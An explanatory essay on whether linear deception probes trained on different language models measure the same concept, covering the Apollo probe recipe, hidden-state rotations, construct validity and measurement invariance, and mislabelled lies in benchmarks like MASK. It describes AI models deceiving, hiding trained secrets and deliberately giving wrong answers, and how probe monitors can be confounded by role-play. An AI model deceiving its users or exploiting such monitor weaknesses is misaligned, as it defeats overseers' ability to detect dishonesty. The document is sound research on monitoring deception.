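# Do Deception Probes Measure the Same Thing in Different Language Models?

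## What is a deception probe, and why does each model get its own?

A deception probe is a small classifier that computes a deception score from a language model's internal numbers as the model processes a text. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe the aim as predicting when an AI system is being strategically deceptive, without necessarily having evidence from its behaviour. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces probes to diagnostic work from 2016, when researchers wanted to know which information a simple linear formula could recover from a network, and at which point inside it. Researchers later began using probes as safety monitors, partly because they need little extra computation. A probe reuses numbers that the model has already computed, whereas the usual alternative is to have a second language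 model read the whole text.

Researchers normally build a new probe for each model. Someone who wants to monitor Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma would therefore have three probes that are all labelled "deception" but may not measure the same thing.

A model can say something false by mistake, without lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition of a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. Deception is broader, and the taxonomy behind the experiments in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) includes evasion, concealment and partial truth, all of which are possible without saying anything false.

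### Hidden states, directions and scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that each layer takes in the list, computes something from it and adds the result back to it. A token's hidden state at a given layer, also called its activation, is the sum of its starting values and everything the layers have added so far. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 80 layers and uses 8,192 numbers per token (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

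A list of 8,192 numbers is a point in a space with 8,192 dimensions. Run a batch of honest texts and a batch of deceptive texts through the model and the result is two clouds of points. A direction is a vector in that space along which a concept, here deception, is supposed to vary. The simplest way to get one is to subtract the centre of one cloud from the centre of the other:

Δμ = μ(deceptive) − μ(honest)

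In a two-dimensional example, if the honest texts have their mean at (1, 0) and the deceptive texts have theirs at (3, 1), the mean difference is (2, 1).

A linear probe scores a new hidden state h by multiplying it with a direction w, number by number, and adding up:

score(h) = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

With w = (2, 1), the deceptive mean scores 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 and the honest mean scores 2. Logistic regression adds a constant to this score and squashes the result to between 0 and 1, which turns it into a probability. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes logistic regression at a single layer and token as the most studied kind of probe. Newer designs replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, or take in many layers and tokens at once. Linear probes are the most convenient for comparing models because each one learns only a vector and a constant.

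That vector need not be the mean difference. Suppose the points of each cloud scatter widely along the first coordinate (variance 4) and less along the second (variance 1). The first coordinate is then a noisier guide, and a good classifier trusts it less. The standard correction divides the mean difference by the spread, and Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write the general form as

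w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Σ is the matrix that records how the examples scatter within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how far to ignore that scatter. A very large λ gives back the mean difference. With λ at zero, the example yields (0.5, 1) in place of (2, 1). The cosine between the two, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, is 0.8. So one model and one set of examples have already produced two different "deception directions".

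### Judging a probe

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive example scores above a random honest one. Suppose two deceptive replies score 7 and 4, and two honest replies score 5 and 2. The deceptive reply scores higher in three of the four possible deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and an AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest examples above deceptive ones.

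A monitor also needs a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. At a threshold of 6, only the reply that scored 7 raises an alarm. Recall, the share of deceptive cases that raise an alarm, is then one half. The false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, is zero. At a threshold of 3, recall rises to 1 and the false positive rate to one half. The AUROC is 0.75 at both thresholds because it depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score wouldn't change the AUROC, but with the threshold still at 6, three of the four replies would raise an alarm.

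A good AUROC shows that the hidden states differ between the two sets of examples. It doesn't show that the model's behaviour depends on the direction the probe found. Steering is a way to check: add the direction to the hidden states while the model is writing, and see what changes. Sadeghi and Becker use the rule

h → h + a‖h‖w

where w has length 1, ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state and a sets the strength of the push. An early demonstration is in *Representation Engineering* (2023), whose experimenters extracted an honesty direction and subtracted it from the hidden states of a model that had just named the world's highest mountain correctly. The model then placed the mountain in the United States.

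The direction that classifies best is often not the one that steers best. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in one model each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The spread-corrected direction reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain mean difference. For truthfulness, though, the spread-corrected direction moved the models' answers only 21 to 64% as far as the mean difference did when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. A comparison of "the truthfulness direction" in two models should therefore use the same formula for both.

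### The recipe

Much of the later work on deception copies or tests a recipe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues published in 2025 in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. The result often goes by the name "Apollo probe", after Apollo Research, the organisation behind it. The central trick is older. *Representation Engineering* already paired an instruction to pretend to be an honest person with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one, and put the same true statement after both. The 2025 recipe goes like this:

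1. Take a plain factual sentence, for instance that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth. Put it after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and again after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The model writes neither version. The experimenter inserts the sentence as if it were the model's reply, which makes it off-policy text, and the reply is word for word the same both times.

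2. Discard the end of the reply. Natarajan and colleagues leave out the last five tokens, so that the material stops at something like "The blue whale is the", where the sentence could still go on to "largest" or to "smallest". Up to that point the words suit an honest speaker and a deceptive one equally well.

3. Run both versions through the model and record the hidden states of the remaining reply tokens at one chosen layer.

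4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts, from a single hidden state, which of the two instructions came before it. A penalty on large weights keeps the fit from latching onto accidents of the sample, a real danger with thousands of weights and a small set of facts.

5. To score a new reply, apply the classifier to each of its tokens and take the average. For the alarm, Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of the model's replies to Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests, would trip it. (Goldowsky-Dill's group had reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate, which Cooney and colleagues revised to 73.2% after correcting the threshold code.)

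Because the paired honest and deceptive examples contain identical replies, a classifier can't separate them by topic, length or vocabulary. Any difference it detects has to come from the instruction. If the honest examples had been about whales and the deceptive ones about bank fraud, the classifier could have scored perfectly by topic alone.

But the labels record only the instruction. The training data contains no lies, only true sentences (or the beginnings of them) that the model processed after being told what sort of person to play. Natarajan and colleagues interpret the resulting probe as a detector of the intent to deceive. That may be right, but the training labels alone can't confirm it.

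The recipe also leaves open the layer, the strength of the penalty, the wording of the instructions and the tokens to train on. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces the original probe on Llama 3.3 70B at layer 22 with a penalty of 10. Natarajan and colleagues use layer 20 and a penalty of 1 on Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen3 32B, *Censored LLMs* searches every layer and ten wordings of the instructions, and settles on layer 47 and the eighth wording. Natarajan and colleagues train on every token before the cut, while Cooney and colleagues train on only the last five tokens before it.

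Cooney and colleagues ran the procedure on 31 open models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and trained a new probe for each. They also trained a new probe for each of their model organisms, which are copies of a model trained to hide something. They could have reused the original model's probe on a copy, but a different model family needs its own probe because the vector from one family has no meaning in another.

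### Why a direction can't simply move to another model

The obvious obstacle is size. The Llama figures below come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, and the Gemma and Qwen figures come from *What are They Thinking?* (2026).

| Model | Layers | Numbers per hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 4,096 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 8,192 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 3,584 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 3,584 |

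A probe for Llama 3 8B has 4,096 weights, but a hidden state in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so the sum that defines the score can't be computed. Neither can the cosine between a Llama direction and a Gemma direction. Layer numbers don't correspond across models either, since layer 30 is close to the end of Llama 3 8B and doesn't exist in Qwen2.5 7B.

Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B have hidden states of the same length, so we can compute a cosine between their two deception directions. But the result is meaningless because each model has its own basis, meaning the set of axes along which its numbers lie. Nothing in training makes the 500th number in Gemma represent the same thing as the 500th number in Qwen.

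*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that the axes are arbitrary by showing that one can rotate a transformer's entire hidden space and get exactly the same outputs. One rotates every token's starting values and everything the layers add to them, then builds the reverse rotation into the weights with which each layer takes in the hidden state, and into the final step that turns the hidden state into predictions. Every layer then receives the same input as before. A rotation doesn't change the length of the hidden state, so the normalisation step between layers, which divides by that length, still works. Many models also multiply each normalised coordinate by a learned scale, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these scales can be merged into the weights of the next block.

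Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied a random rotation to a language model with 200 million parameters and measured how well it predicted text before and after. The loss started at about 3.02 and changed by much less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

Now rotate the two-dimensional example by 90 degrees anticlockwise, which sends every point (x, y) to (−y, x). The honest mean moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the deceptive mean from (3, 1) to (−1, 3). Subtract again, and the direction is (−1, 2) where it used to be (2, 1). The cosine between the old direction and the new one has the numerator

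2×(−1) + 1×2 = 0

so the cosine is 0. On paper the two directions have nothing in common. Yet the model gives the same output for every input, and the new probe gives the same scores as the old one did: (−1, 2) · (−1, 3) = 7 for the deceptive mean and (−1, 2) · (0, 1) = 2 for the honest mean. What does break is the old probe on the rotated model. With w = (2, 1) both means score 1, and the probe can no longer tell them apart.

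The choice of 90 degrees was arbitrary. A half turn would have given a cosine of −1, and other rotations can give any value in between. In high dimensions, unrelated directions also tend to have a cosine near 0. For two random vectors with 3,584 components, it is typically within a few hundredths of 0. A raw cosine near 0 between Gemma and Qwen is therefore expected whether or not the two models represent deception in the same way.

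The axes of a trained model are not completely arbitrary, because a few coordinates tend to carry far larger values than the rest. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, which handles each coordinate separately. But even if the optimiser favours axes in general, that would not make a given concept fall on axis 12 rather than axis 3,000. The numbering would still be arbitrary, so matching axes by number would not make two models comparable.

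The scale of hidden states also differs between models. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much the numbers in a hidden state vary within one class of examples. The average variance was about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model, so the same raw score could be very large in one model and negligible in the other.

### What "the same" could refer to

Someone who says that Llama and Qwen have the same deception probe may only mean that experimenters built both probes the same way, using the same instructions and facts, the same kind of classifier, and the same rule for picking a layer. This is easy to check, at least when the experimenters record their choices, but it would still be true if one of the probes were useless.

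They may mean that the directions agree once the two spaces are aligned. In the rotated example, the alignment is the quarter turn. Applying it to (2, 1) gives (−1, 2), so the cosine goes from 0 to 1. For two models that different companies trained separately, nobody knows the right alignment beforehand, and an exact one may not exist. Researchers have to estimate it, for instance by running the same neutral texts through both models and fitting a map from one model's hidden states to the other's.

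Or they may mean that both probes measure the same concept, which is what somebody relying on the alarm cares about. Similar directions don't guarantee this, because both probes could be responding to the model playing a shady character and miss a lie told in a polite and helpful voice. Different directions don't rule it out either. For example, (2, 1) and (0.5, 1) are different directions in a single model, and both give the deceptive mean a higher score than the honest one.

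## What would it take for two probes to measure the same concept?

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. They cannot measure a person's anxiety directly, so they use a test and have to argue that its score reflects anxiety. The concept a test is meant to measure is called its construct, and construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of that construct. Here the construct is deception, and each model's probe is a separate test of it.

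### Evidence that a score measures a construct

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to validate a test of an attribute when there is no fully adequate criterion to check the test against. In its hypothetical example, scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. X may measure proneness to anxiety, or it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Further studies find that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Only the anxiety interpretation fits this whole pattern.

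Cronbach and Meehl call such a system of expected relations a nomological network, meaning a network of laws. In their account, two very different procedures measure the same thing if the network links both to the same construct. For example, physicists speak of the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a room, although they can't measure the two in the same way.

So the Llama and Qwen probes can look different and still measure the same concept, but a theory of deception has to predict how each one should score, and the predictions have to hold in both models. Such a theory might predict a high score when a model hides something from a person it has reason to mislead, a low score when it makes an honest mistake, and the same score whether the reply is in English or French.

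People also have to agree on the theory that defines the concept. Cronbach and Meehl describe one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" only for overt assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Likewise, flagging an evasive but accurate answer is a success under the broad definition of deception that Natarajan and colleagues use, but a false positive for someone who only wants to catch lies. Jacobs and Wallach brought this framework from the social sciences to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). They call concepts with competing definitions contested, and they ask whoever builds a measure to state which meaning it uses, without asking everyone to settle on one.

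Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the argument into a set of comparisons. Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct. Discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement with measures of other constructs, beyond what the relation between the constructs would produce. Researchers need both because test scores depend on the method of measurement as well as the trait. In data on schoolchildren from 1934, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The word-association test was unreliable, which explains part of the low figure, but the ratings still seem to have reflected how children rate each other more than they reflected courtesy.

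Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between very similar methods as evidence of reliability, and agreement between very different methods as evidence of validity. For a deception probe, the method is the training recipe. If a Llama probe and a Qwen probe are both trained on the same sentences about blue whales, their agreement on new replies is closer to evidence of reliability. Agreement between a Llama probe trained on instructed pretence and a Qwen probe trained on, say, false reports about a bank balance would be stronger evidence that they measure the same concept. That agreement should also be higher than the agreement between a deception probe and a sentiment probe made with the same recipe.

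Jacobs and Wallach describe how agreement between measures can mislead. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest as a new offence. Its scores would probably correlate with those of other tools that rely on arrests, and the correlation would hide that they all miss crimes that don't lead to an arrest and count false arrests as offences.

### Why a high accuracy leaves the question open

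Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, names two main threats to construct validity, and a single test can have both. The first is construct underrepresentation, which means the test measures too little of the construct. A deception probe that detects false statements but misses concealment would have this fault. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, which means the score varies with something other than the construct. This can lower scores, as when a history exam has such difficult wording that poor readers get low marks however much history they know. It can also raise scores, as when a clue in the exam's format lets people answer correctly without knowing the history.

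Role-play could be a clue of that sort for a deception probe. Suppose an experimenter tests a probe on 200 replies:

| | Role-play | No role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 |
| Honest | 5 | 95 |

A detector that responds only to role-play gets 95 of the deceptive replies and 95 of the honest ones right, so its accuracy is 95%. A real deception detector that errs on 5% of replies, whether or not they contain role-play, has the same accuracy. Role-play and deception are either both present or both absent in 190 of the replies, so only the other 10 can show which one a detector responds to. The role-play detector gets all 10 wrong, and the deception detector should get nine or ten right.

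If the experimenter had instead collected 50 replies for each cell of the table, the role-play detector would have scored 50% and the deception detector would still have scored 95%. Collecting more replies in the original proportions would have left both at 95%.

Most real probes are probably neither pure case. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows with a line of algebra how a mixture can pass unnoticed. Let T be 1 for cases with the target concept and 0 for the others, let N do the same for a confound, and compare two scores:

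s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

If α = 0.6, with deception as the target and role-play as the confound, honest replies score 0 or 0.6 on s₂, and deceptive ones score 1 or 1.6. Every deceptive reply still scores above every honest one, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. But adding role-play to an honest reply raises its s₂ score more than halfway to that of a deceptive reply without role-play. If the Llama probe had α = 0.1 and the Qwen probe had α = 0.6, both would have an AUROC of 1 but would measure different mixtures of deception and role-play.

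Klein found this in practice with Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, though for concepts other than deception. In one experiment, the probes were trained to detect a reviewer's opinion of a restaurant's service, and the confound was the reviewer's opinion of the food, which matched the opinion of the service in 90% of the training reviews. Klein then compared probes that were statistically equivalent in AUROC, using pairs of reviews that differed only in what they said about the food. Changing the food opinion moved the service score by 54 to 83% of the gap between good and bad service in Qwen, depending on the probe, and by 25 to 63% in Gemma. These differences did not show up in AUROC, which was at best 0.97 in Qwen and 0.98 in Gemma.

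When Klein trained on reviews in which the two opinions were unrelated, the most accurate Qwen probes moved by only 2 to 28%. In another experiment, probes picked up first-person wording as a sign of sentiment when the training sample tied the two together, even though such wording is about equally common in positive and negative product reviews. The confound came from the choice of examples, so probes trained on the same examples in two model families could easily share it.

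Cases where target and confound disagree are therefore valuable, but they can't be the whole test. Klein points out that a score that reverses the confound gets all of those cases right. In the example above, a detector of the *absence* of role-play would get all 10 conflicting replies right and the other 190 wrong.

A published truthfulness probe has already failed a test of this kind. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recount their earlier work on the probe, which did well on a dataset of sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even though they let the probe train on other negated sentences. Whatever the probe had learned matched truth only in sentences without negations.

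### Causes, beliefs and use

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think the tradition of Cronbach and Meehl puts too much weight on correlations. They propose that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. They want researchers to focus more on how the attribute produces the score and less on how the score relates to other measures.

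The causal definition rules out the pure role-play detector. Its output correlates strongly with deception in the 200 replies, but changing a reply from honest to deceptive while keeping the role-play constant would not change that output, so the detector does not measure deception, however accurate it is. The mixture s₂ is harder to rule out. Deception does cause variation in s₂, so s₂ seems to meet the causal definition even though it also depends on role-play. Someone who wants to rely on a monitor therefore needs both the causal condition and discriminant evidence.

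Causal claims are easier to test in language models than in people, because experimenters can edit the text or the hidden states and run the model again. Herrmann and Levinstein build this access into their criteria for a belief-like representation, which a model would need in order to lie. They ask for four things:

- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on questions to which the model should know the answer.
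- Coherence: a statement and its negation get opposite readings, and a rewording gets the same reading as the original.
- Uniformity: one way of reading the representation works across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the representation when it produces its output.

Each of these criteria can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model meets them. If a model didn't, it would be hard to say what a lie probe in it measured, since the model would have no belief for a statement to contradict.

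A direction that steers a model's behavior may not be one the model needs for that behavior. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed language models in a text maze where an unavoidable wind carries the player to a tile worth plus or minus 15 points. In some runs, the environment announces the outcome three moves ahead. From the hidden states, they extracted a direction that separates good outcomes from bad ones. Adding it in Qwen3 4B changed 3.8% of the model's moves, while other directions of the same size changed at most 1%. But the announcements changed between 24 and 41% of moves, and removing the direction barely altered the difference between the model's responses to good and bad news (0.303 against 0.313). The model could evidently respond to the news without this direction at the layer they tested.

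They also found a failure of discriminant validity. A direction fitted on runs with an announcement lost between 45 and 76% of its advantage over chance in runs without one, even when the environment stated the points won or lost in the same words in both. If the direction measured how good the outcome was, it shouldn't matter how the model learned of it. A deception probe could similarly depend on whether the system prompt had mentioned deception.

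### Measurement invariance

Suppose that both probes do respond to deception. Their scores might still not be comparable. Psychologists have the same worry when they give one questionnaire in two countries, and they write the relation as

score = intercept + loading × construct + error

Let the construct be 0 for an honest reply and 1 for a fully deceptive one. The intercept is then the average score of an honest reply, the loading is how much the score rises as the construct goes from 0 to 1, and the error is everything else that affects the score. Measurement invariance means that this relation is the same in every group, here every model. Psychologists usually test it in three steps, each stricter than the last.

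The first step is to test for configural invariance, which means that the measures have the same structure in each model. This requires several measures per model. An experimenter could build three probes in each, one from instructed lies, one from hidden information and one from deliberate underperformance. Suppose the three scores rise and fall together in Llama, but in Qwen the underperformance score varies independently of the other two. Then "deception" refers to one variable in Llama and at least two in Qwen, and comparing the size of the two models' scores makes no sense.

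The second step, metric invariance, requires the loading to be the same in both models. A given increase in deception then adds the same amount to the score in both, so differences in score are comparable. If editing a prompt raises the score by 3 points in both Llama and Qwen, the edit has made both models more deceptive by the same amount. One still can't compare a score of 6 in Llama with a score of 6 in Qwen.

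Comparing scores directly between models also requires the intercepts to match (scalar invariance). Two equally deceptive replies then get the same score on average, whichever model wrote them. A shared alarm threshold requires this level of invariance, and the errors must also be similar in size for the threshold to give the same false positive rate in each model.

Here are three invented probes with normally distributed errors and a threshold of 4.5:

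| Probe | Intercept | Loading | Standard deviation of error | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 84% | 16% |
| Qwen, smaller loading | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.92 | 31% | 0.6% |
| Qwen, higher intercept | 4.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 98% | 50% |

All three probes rank replies equally well, because the AUROC depends only on the loading relative to the error. A positive loading that is large compared with the error is enough to rank one model's replies by suspicion. But the Llama threshold would miss most deception with the first Qwen probe and flag half of all honest replies with the second.

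Li and colleagues found that the size of score differences can change within a single model while ranking does not. In Qwen3 4B, the AUROC for telling good news from bad stayed flat over the three moves after an announcement, while the distance between the average scores grew. The distance also grew in Qwen3 8B and GPT-oss 20B, but it shrank in Gemma 3 4B.

Raw probe scores will almost never have equal loadings and intercepts, because the scale of hidden states differs so much between models. This difference is easy to remove by subtracting the average honest score and dividing by the gap between the honest and deceptive averages. The three probes in the table then become identical, with honest replies at 0 and deceptive ones at 1. But a correction worked out on one set of examples must also hold for another. If instructed lies average 1 in both models after the correction, but hidden information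 averages 0.9 in Llama and 0.4 in Qwen, no single rescaling will make the two probes agree.

Confounds can produce such mismatches. If a probe responds partly to role-play, and one model's users ask for a lot of fiction, that model's honest replies will score higher on average. This raises the intercept in the equation, even though the model is no more deceptive.

Scores alone can't show whether two probes measure the same concept. When Qwen's replies score higher than Llama's, Qwen may be deceiving more or its probe may have a higher intercept, and the scores fit both explanations equally well. Comparing the two intercepts requires some comparable evidence, independent of the probes, of how deceptive each reply was. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of dating websites, where men exaggerate their height more often than women do, and by more, so a man and a woman of the same height will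 on average report different figures. Someone could detect this difference by measuring them with a tape measure. They also discuss a model that US health systems used to select patients for extra care, with predicted costs standing in for need. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health, which researchers could find out because they had a record of patients' health separate from the costs.

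### Do two models have the same thing to measure?

All of this assumes that deception exists as an internal property in both models, which a sceptic can deny. People coined the word to describe human behaviour, and nothing guarantees that training gave Llama and Qwen a shared internal property that matches it. Instructed lying, flattery and concealment might depend on separate mechanisms, divided up differently in each model. By the standard of Borsboom and colleagues, a probe can't be valid for an attribute that doesn't exist.

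Some evidence suggests this kind of fragmentation even for truth, a simpler concept. Herrmann and Levinstein cite an experiment in which the truth direction for plain statements about cities seemed to differ from the one for negated statements within the same model. They call this weak evidence against uniformity, and better methods may still find one underlying representation.

Jerry Fodor raised a more philosophical version of this doubt. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and occasionally when they see a horse in poor light. The natural reading is that the state represents dogs and the horse is a mistake. The state could also represent "dog, or horse in poor light", which it correlates with even better, and then there was no mistake. We can't tell from the correlations which reading is right. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies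 this disjunction problem to evidence that different AI models arrange the same inputs in similar ways. Such evidence shows that the models organise information alike, but not what any of their internal states represents. Two deception probes could agree on every reply because both respond to "deception or fiction" rather than to deception alone.

The usual answer is that a state's role in the system determines what it represents. Landau and Keren review theories on which a state is about dogs because it has the function of guiding behaviour towards dogs. In the older versions, evolution supplies the function, which would rule out language models. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows learning and feedback to supply it too. On his view, a state in Llama could represent deception if training had preserved it because later layers used it for deceiving, for instance to keep a false story consistent.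 If the state was also active when the model wrote fiction, but those layers did not use it for deceiving there, that activation would count as an error. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly argue that a representation is belief-like to the degree that it can fruitfully play the role of belief.

If role is what counts, Llama and Qwen don't need the same mechanism, just as a pendulum clock and a quartz watch both keep time. The role could belong to one direction in Llama and to several in Qwen. (A single linear probe might then do well in Llama and poorly in Qwen, which would be a fault of the probe and not a sign that Qwen lacks the concept.)

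This seems to be the better view for anyone who wants to monitor models, since an operator cares about what the state does, not whether it is in some deeper sense the same state across models. The difficulty is then in describing the role. "Scores high on deceptive replies" is too loose, because a role-play detector satisfies it on the 200 replies above. But no two models could share a role if its description listed every effect of the state.

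In the maze experiment, Li and colleagues found that a direction fitted on outcomes reported as numbers kept at least 87% of its advantage over chance when the environment reported them in words. This held in the Qwen models, Gemma and GPT-oss. Gemma was the only model in which the gap between good and bad news shrank as the event approached. Its direction was also weak, with an AUROC of 0.58 on the numerical reports. Whether Gemma has "the same" direction as the others depends on whether we define valence, the goodness or badness of a state, to include a response that grows as an event approaches. Experimenters studying deception would likewise have to decide whether its role includes concealment, or lies told inside a story. They would have to decide before seeing the scores, because otherwise they could redefine the concept to explain away any mismatch between two models.

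## Are the examples labelled "deceptive" really deceptive in every model?

Comparing a Llama probe with a Qwen probe requires replies from both models that are already labelled deceptive or honest. If the labels are wrong for one model, a probe that detects deception will score poorly on that model, and one that detects something else may score well.

### Lies and things that resemble them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Under this definition he is lying, because he believes his comrade is somewhere else,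 even though the comrade happens to be in the cemetery.

Philosophers disagree about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. A witness who gives false testimony out of fear of the defendant may not want anyone to believe it, but many would still call it a lie. Cooney and colleagues leave intention out of their definition. So does *Telling FIBS*, which targets the "knowing falsehood", a statement the model believes is false. Smith and colleagues are concerned with strategic deception, which is narrower because the system must be systematically trying to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome.

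Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a customer that a ticket is refundable when it isn't. There are at least five explanations:

| | What the model believes | Why it gives this reply |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The ticket is refundable | It is trying to answer correctly |
| Lie without strategy | The ticket isn't refundable | Its instructions demand this reply |
| Strategic deception | The ticket isn't refundable | It wants the customer to buy |
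| Role-play | The conversation is fiction | It is playing a dishonest clerk |
| Conditioned reflex | Possibly nothing about refunds | Training tied the reply to a cue in the prompt |

The customer sees the same sentence in all five cases.

Smith and colleagues explain the reflex with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it were trying to influence what its owner believes, it should stop whining once the owner is clearly sceptical. They suspect that a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice has likewise learned only a habit, and probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

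### Why behaviour rarely settles the label

Their argument starts from how we ordinarily explain actions by beliefs and desires. If we know two of the three, we can often work out the third. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, so what it does is evidence of what it believes. Nobody knows which desires, if any, to attribute to a language model, so both its beliefs and its desires are unknown. A person's actions can also reveal a belief that they deny holding, but in a plain conversation a model only produces text. If a chatbot asserts something in one conversation and denies it in another, there is no other action to show which it believes.

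One could vary the prompt and see how the answers change, but a new prompt may change the model's beliefs or lead it to role-play.

Smith and colleagues found signs of role-playing in responses to MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they know or have been given. One prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it also described its own stiff posture and adrenaline. MASK counts this reply as dishonest, but it reads more like fiction, and an author doesn't lie to readers by writing a character who lies.

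A change of belief seems to better explain another of their experiments, in which the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) told Gemini that it was Qwen, and Gemini then said it was. After most MASK prompts, the model identified itself as Gemini again once it was told that it could stop role-playing. After the Qwen prompt, only strong evidence or something close to a jailbreak worked. But when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini stopped pretending as soon as it was told to. So a dataset that labels "I am Qwen" as a lie may contain sincere, mistaken statements.

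The same prompt can also work differently in different models. Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would expect to meet various prompts in real use. The Gemini models rated most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts collected from real developers, but Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, did not. Perhaps the secret service prompt produces fiction in Gemini and something closer to a lie in Gemma. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their question is leading, and a model that calls a scenario implausible when asked may not have processed it as implausible while responding to the original prompt. The results therefore cast doubt on the "deceptive" label but don't show that it is wrong.

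An early version of one dataset asked models a question about viruses, told them that the right answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and required a single-letter answer. If a model knew the right answer but gave a wrong letter, that was supposed to count as a lie. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan, which looks like a clumsy refusal. Smith and colleagues conclude that experimenters have to check such a test by hand before using it on another model.

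### One dataset, different labels

Even without role-play, a false statement is a lie only in a model that has the information to identify it as false. The Apollo recipe avoids this problem in training, because its labels record only which instruction the model received. But someone still has to decide which responses count as lies when testing the probe.

Suppose a test set contains 100 false statements, and Llama knows the truth in 90 cases but Qwen in only 60. The experimenter labels all 100 as lies in both models. Now take a perfect lie detector, which gives every real lie a high score and gives honest mistakes the same low score as honest truths. A mistake ties with a truth, and a tie counts as half a win in the AUROC:

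Llama: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

Qwen: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80

The detector is perfect in both models, yet it appears to work much better in Llama.

Cooney and colleagues deal with this by keeping, for each model, only the questions it answers correctly under a neutral prompt. This makes the labels more accurate, but each model now has its own test set, and a model that answers fewer questions correctly is probably tested on easier ones. An experimenter could use only the questions that every model answers correctly, but this would limit the test to very well-known facts.

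*Telling FIBS* instead trains its probes on contextual falsehoods, where the conversation itself contains the truth. If a tool reports that a payment has failed and the model tells the user that it went through, any competent model has the evidence to know this is false, so the same label applies to every model. The dataset has 163,016 transcripts, with an estimated label error rate of 0.74% when Claude Fable 5 is the referee. The paper calls all other knowing falsehoods introspective, because their label depends on the model. For example, if two models both deny having a certain hidden goal, one can be lying while the other is telling the truth.

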